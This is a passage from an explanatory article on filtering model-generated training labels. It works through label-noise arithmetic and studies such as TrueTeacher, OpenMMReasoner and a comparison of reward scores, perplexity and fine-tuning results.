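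Wang and colleagues conclude that 300,000 labels contained too little information and 700,000 too much noise. They don't report label accuracy at each size, but a simple calculation shows how such a peak can arise. Random errors in a choice between two options shrink the average signal by a factor of 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the labels. The number of examples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. So N noisy labels are worth roughly

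N(2a − 1)²

correct ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the most confident 300,000 labels are 95% accurate, the next 200,000 are 80% accurate and the next 200,000 are 55% accurate:

| Labels kept | Accuracy | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 95.0% | 243,000 |
| 500,000 | 89.0% | 304,000 |
| 700,000 | 79.3% | 240,000 |

Under this formula, an extra label helps if its accuracy is above the midpoint between 50% and the average accuracy of the labels already kept. If those labels are 95% accurate, the break-even point is 72.5%, so a filter that rejects everything below 90% would be too strict.

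The calculation treats all correct labels as equally useful, which is doubtful when the filter ranks them by confidence, because the 300,000 most confident labels probably come from the easiest pairs. Researchers could test whether this matters by training on 300,000 labels drawn at random from the best 500,000. If these worked better than the 300,000 most confident ones, the problem would be the selection of easy pairs and not just having fewer labels.

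The same project also discarded rationales, but this wasted only computation because every label still had a rationale. A separate model wrote four rationales for each label, and the researchers kept the one most specific to that pair of responses. This worked better than generating a single rationale, but generating eight brought little further improvement.

### More accurate labels without a better model

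In *TrueTeacher* (2023), Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues found that filtering their training set made it more accurate but didn't produce a better model. They used FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to label whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarized, then trained a much smaller model, T5-11B, on those labels. Nearly all the errors were summaries wrongly labelled consistent, so the researchers asked FLAN-PaLM whether it was sure about each summary it had labelled consistent and discarded those for which it answered no.

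Filtering removed 15% of the data and raised label accuracy by roughly 5%, from about 89%. But the smaller model's ROC-AUC was 86 with filtering and 86.4 without it. ROC-AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that the model scores a randomly chosen consistent summary higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

If accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, the filter discarded about nine correct labels and six wrong ones out of every 100. (The researchers' own reading of the discarded examples suggested that most were wrong, so these figures are rough.) A filter with the same T and F would matter much more if the labels were worse to begin with. The table applies the earlier formula:

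| Accuracy before filtering | Value of 100 labels, unfiltered | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 61 correct labels | 66 |
| 75% | 25 | 39 |
| 60% | 4 | 17 |

When the labels start at 89% accuracy, filtering helps little, partly because it removes almost as much information as noise. Other factors must also matter, since both training sets apparently had 100,000 examples, which should have favoured the filtered one. Gekhman and colleagues point to the high initial accuracy and the smaller model's tolerance of noise. The filter may also have removed borderline summaries that were particularly useful for training.

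Filters that don't test whether an answer is right can lower performance. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project that trains models to reason about images and text, tried removing very short solutions and, separately, selecting problems by difficulty. Both lowered performance, which the paper attributes to less varied answers, and the developers kept all 583,000 examples. If such a filter removes correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, the training set shrinks but the share of correct solutions stays the same.

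### When a high score is misleading

A filter can also select for a quality that doesn't help the model being trained. Qian and colleagues compared four sets of solutions to the 34,000 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved. They scored each set with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and measured its *perplexity*, which is lower when the small model assigns the text a higher probability.

The small model was trained in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word in a solution equal weight, while *dynamic fine-tuning* gives less weight to words the model considers unlikely. The last two columns give average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

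| Source of the solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Supplied with the problems | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| Small model, corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| Small model | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7% | 37.1% |

With dynamic fine-tuning, the ranking by accuracy is exactly the reverse of the ranking by reward score. Qian and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2's corrections improved the reasoning but put it in a compressed style that was hard for the small model to learn. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected the solutions while imitating the small model's style, the reward score fell to 1.37 and accuracy rose to 39.1%.

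The result depends partly on the training method. Dynamic fine-tuning favours text that resembles the model's own writing, because it gives less weight to unlikely words. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-5.2's solutions did slightly better than the small model's own, and for DeepSeek-Math-7B the model's own solutions did worst of the three sets tested. Perplexity isn't a reliable guide either. Solutions that GPT-5.2 corrected in the small model's style had a higher perplexity (1.78) than the uncorrected ones, but reached 38.2%.

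The comparison also favours self-labels because it includes only problems the small model had solved at least once. This leaves out the 66,000 problems for which a stronger model's solutions would be most valuable.

The small model's own solutions had all passed an answer check, so these results aren't evidence against checking answers. The study shows that a reward score can be a poor way to choose among sources of solutions, but it didn't test whether selecting the highest-scoring of the small model's own solutions would help. Some of the low scores were probably deserved. In one solution that passed the check, the model sets up the wrong equation for a puzzle about two people's ages and reaches the right answer, 25, only because it also gets the other person's age wrong.

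### Where filtering is essential

Lee and colleagues' multiplication models got 31% of the 5-by-6 problems right, while about 89% of FLAN-PaLM's labels were correct. A filter that removes most of the errors can turn the multiplication models' answers from an unusable training set into a good one, but even a perfect filter could raise the accuracy of FLAN-PaLM's labels by only about 11 points.

The source of the errors and whether training is repeated also matter. T5-11B was trained once, on another model's mistakes, but repeated training on a model's own mistakes can set off an error avalanche. GRAM-R² repeated its self-training, and its loosest filter did worse than its moderate one.

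Developers can test a filter on their own task by training separately on all the samples, on only those that pass the filter, and on an equal number chosen at random. If the filtered set beats the random one but not the full one, the filter chooses good labels but discards too many, so the developers should loosen it or label more problems. If the filtered set doesn't beat the random one, the filter isn't removing anything that hurts training. The comparison needs some hard test problems with gold labels, scored separately from the easy ones.
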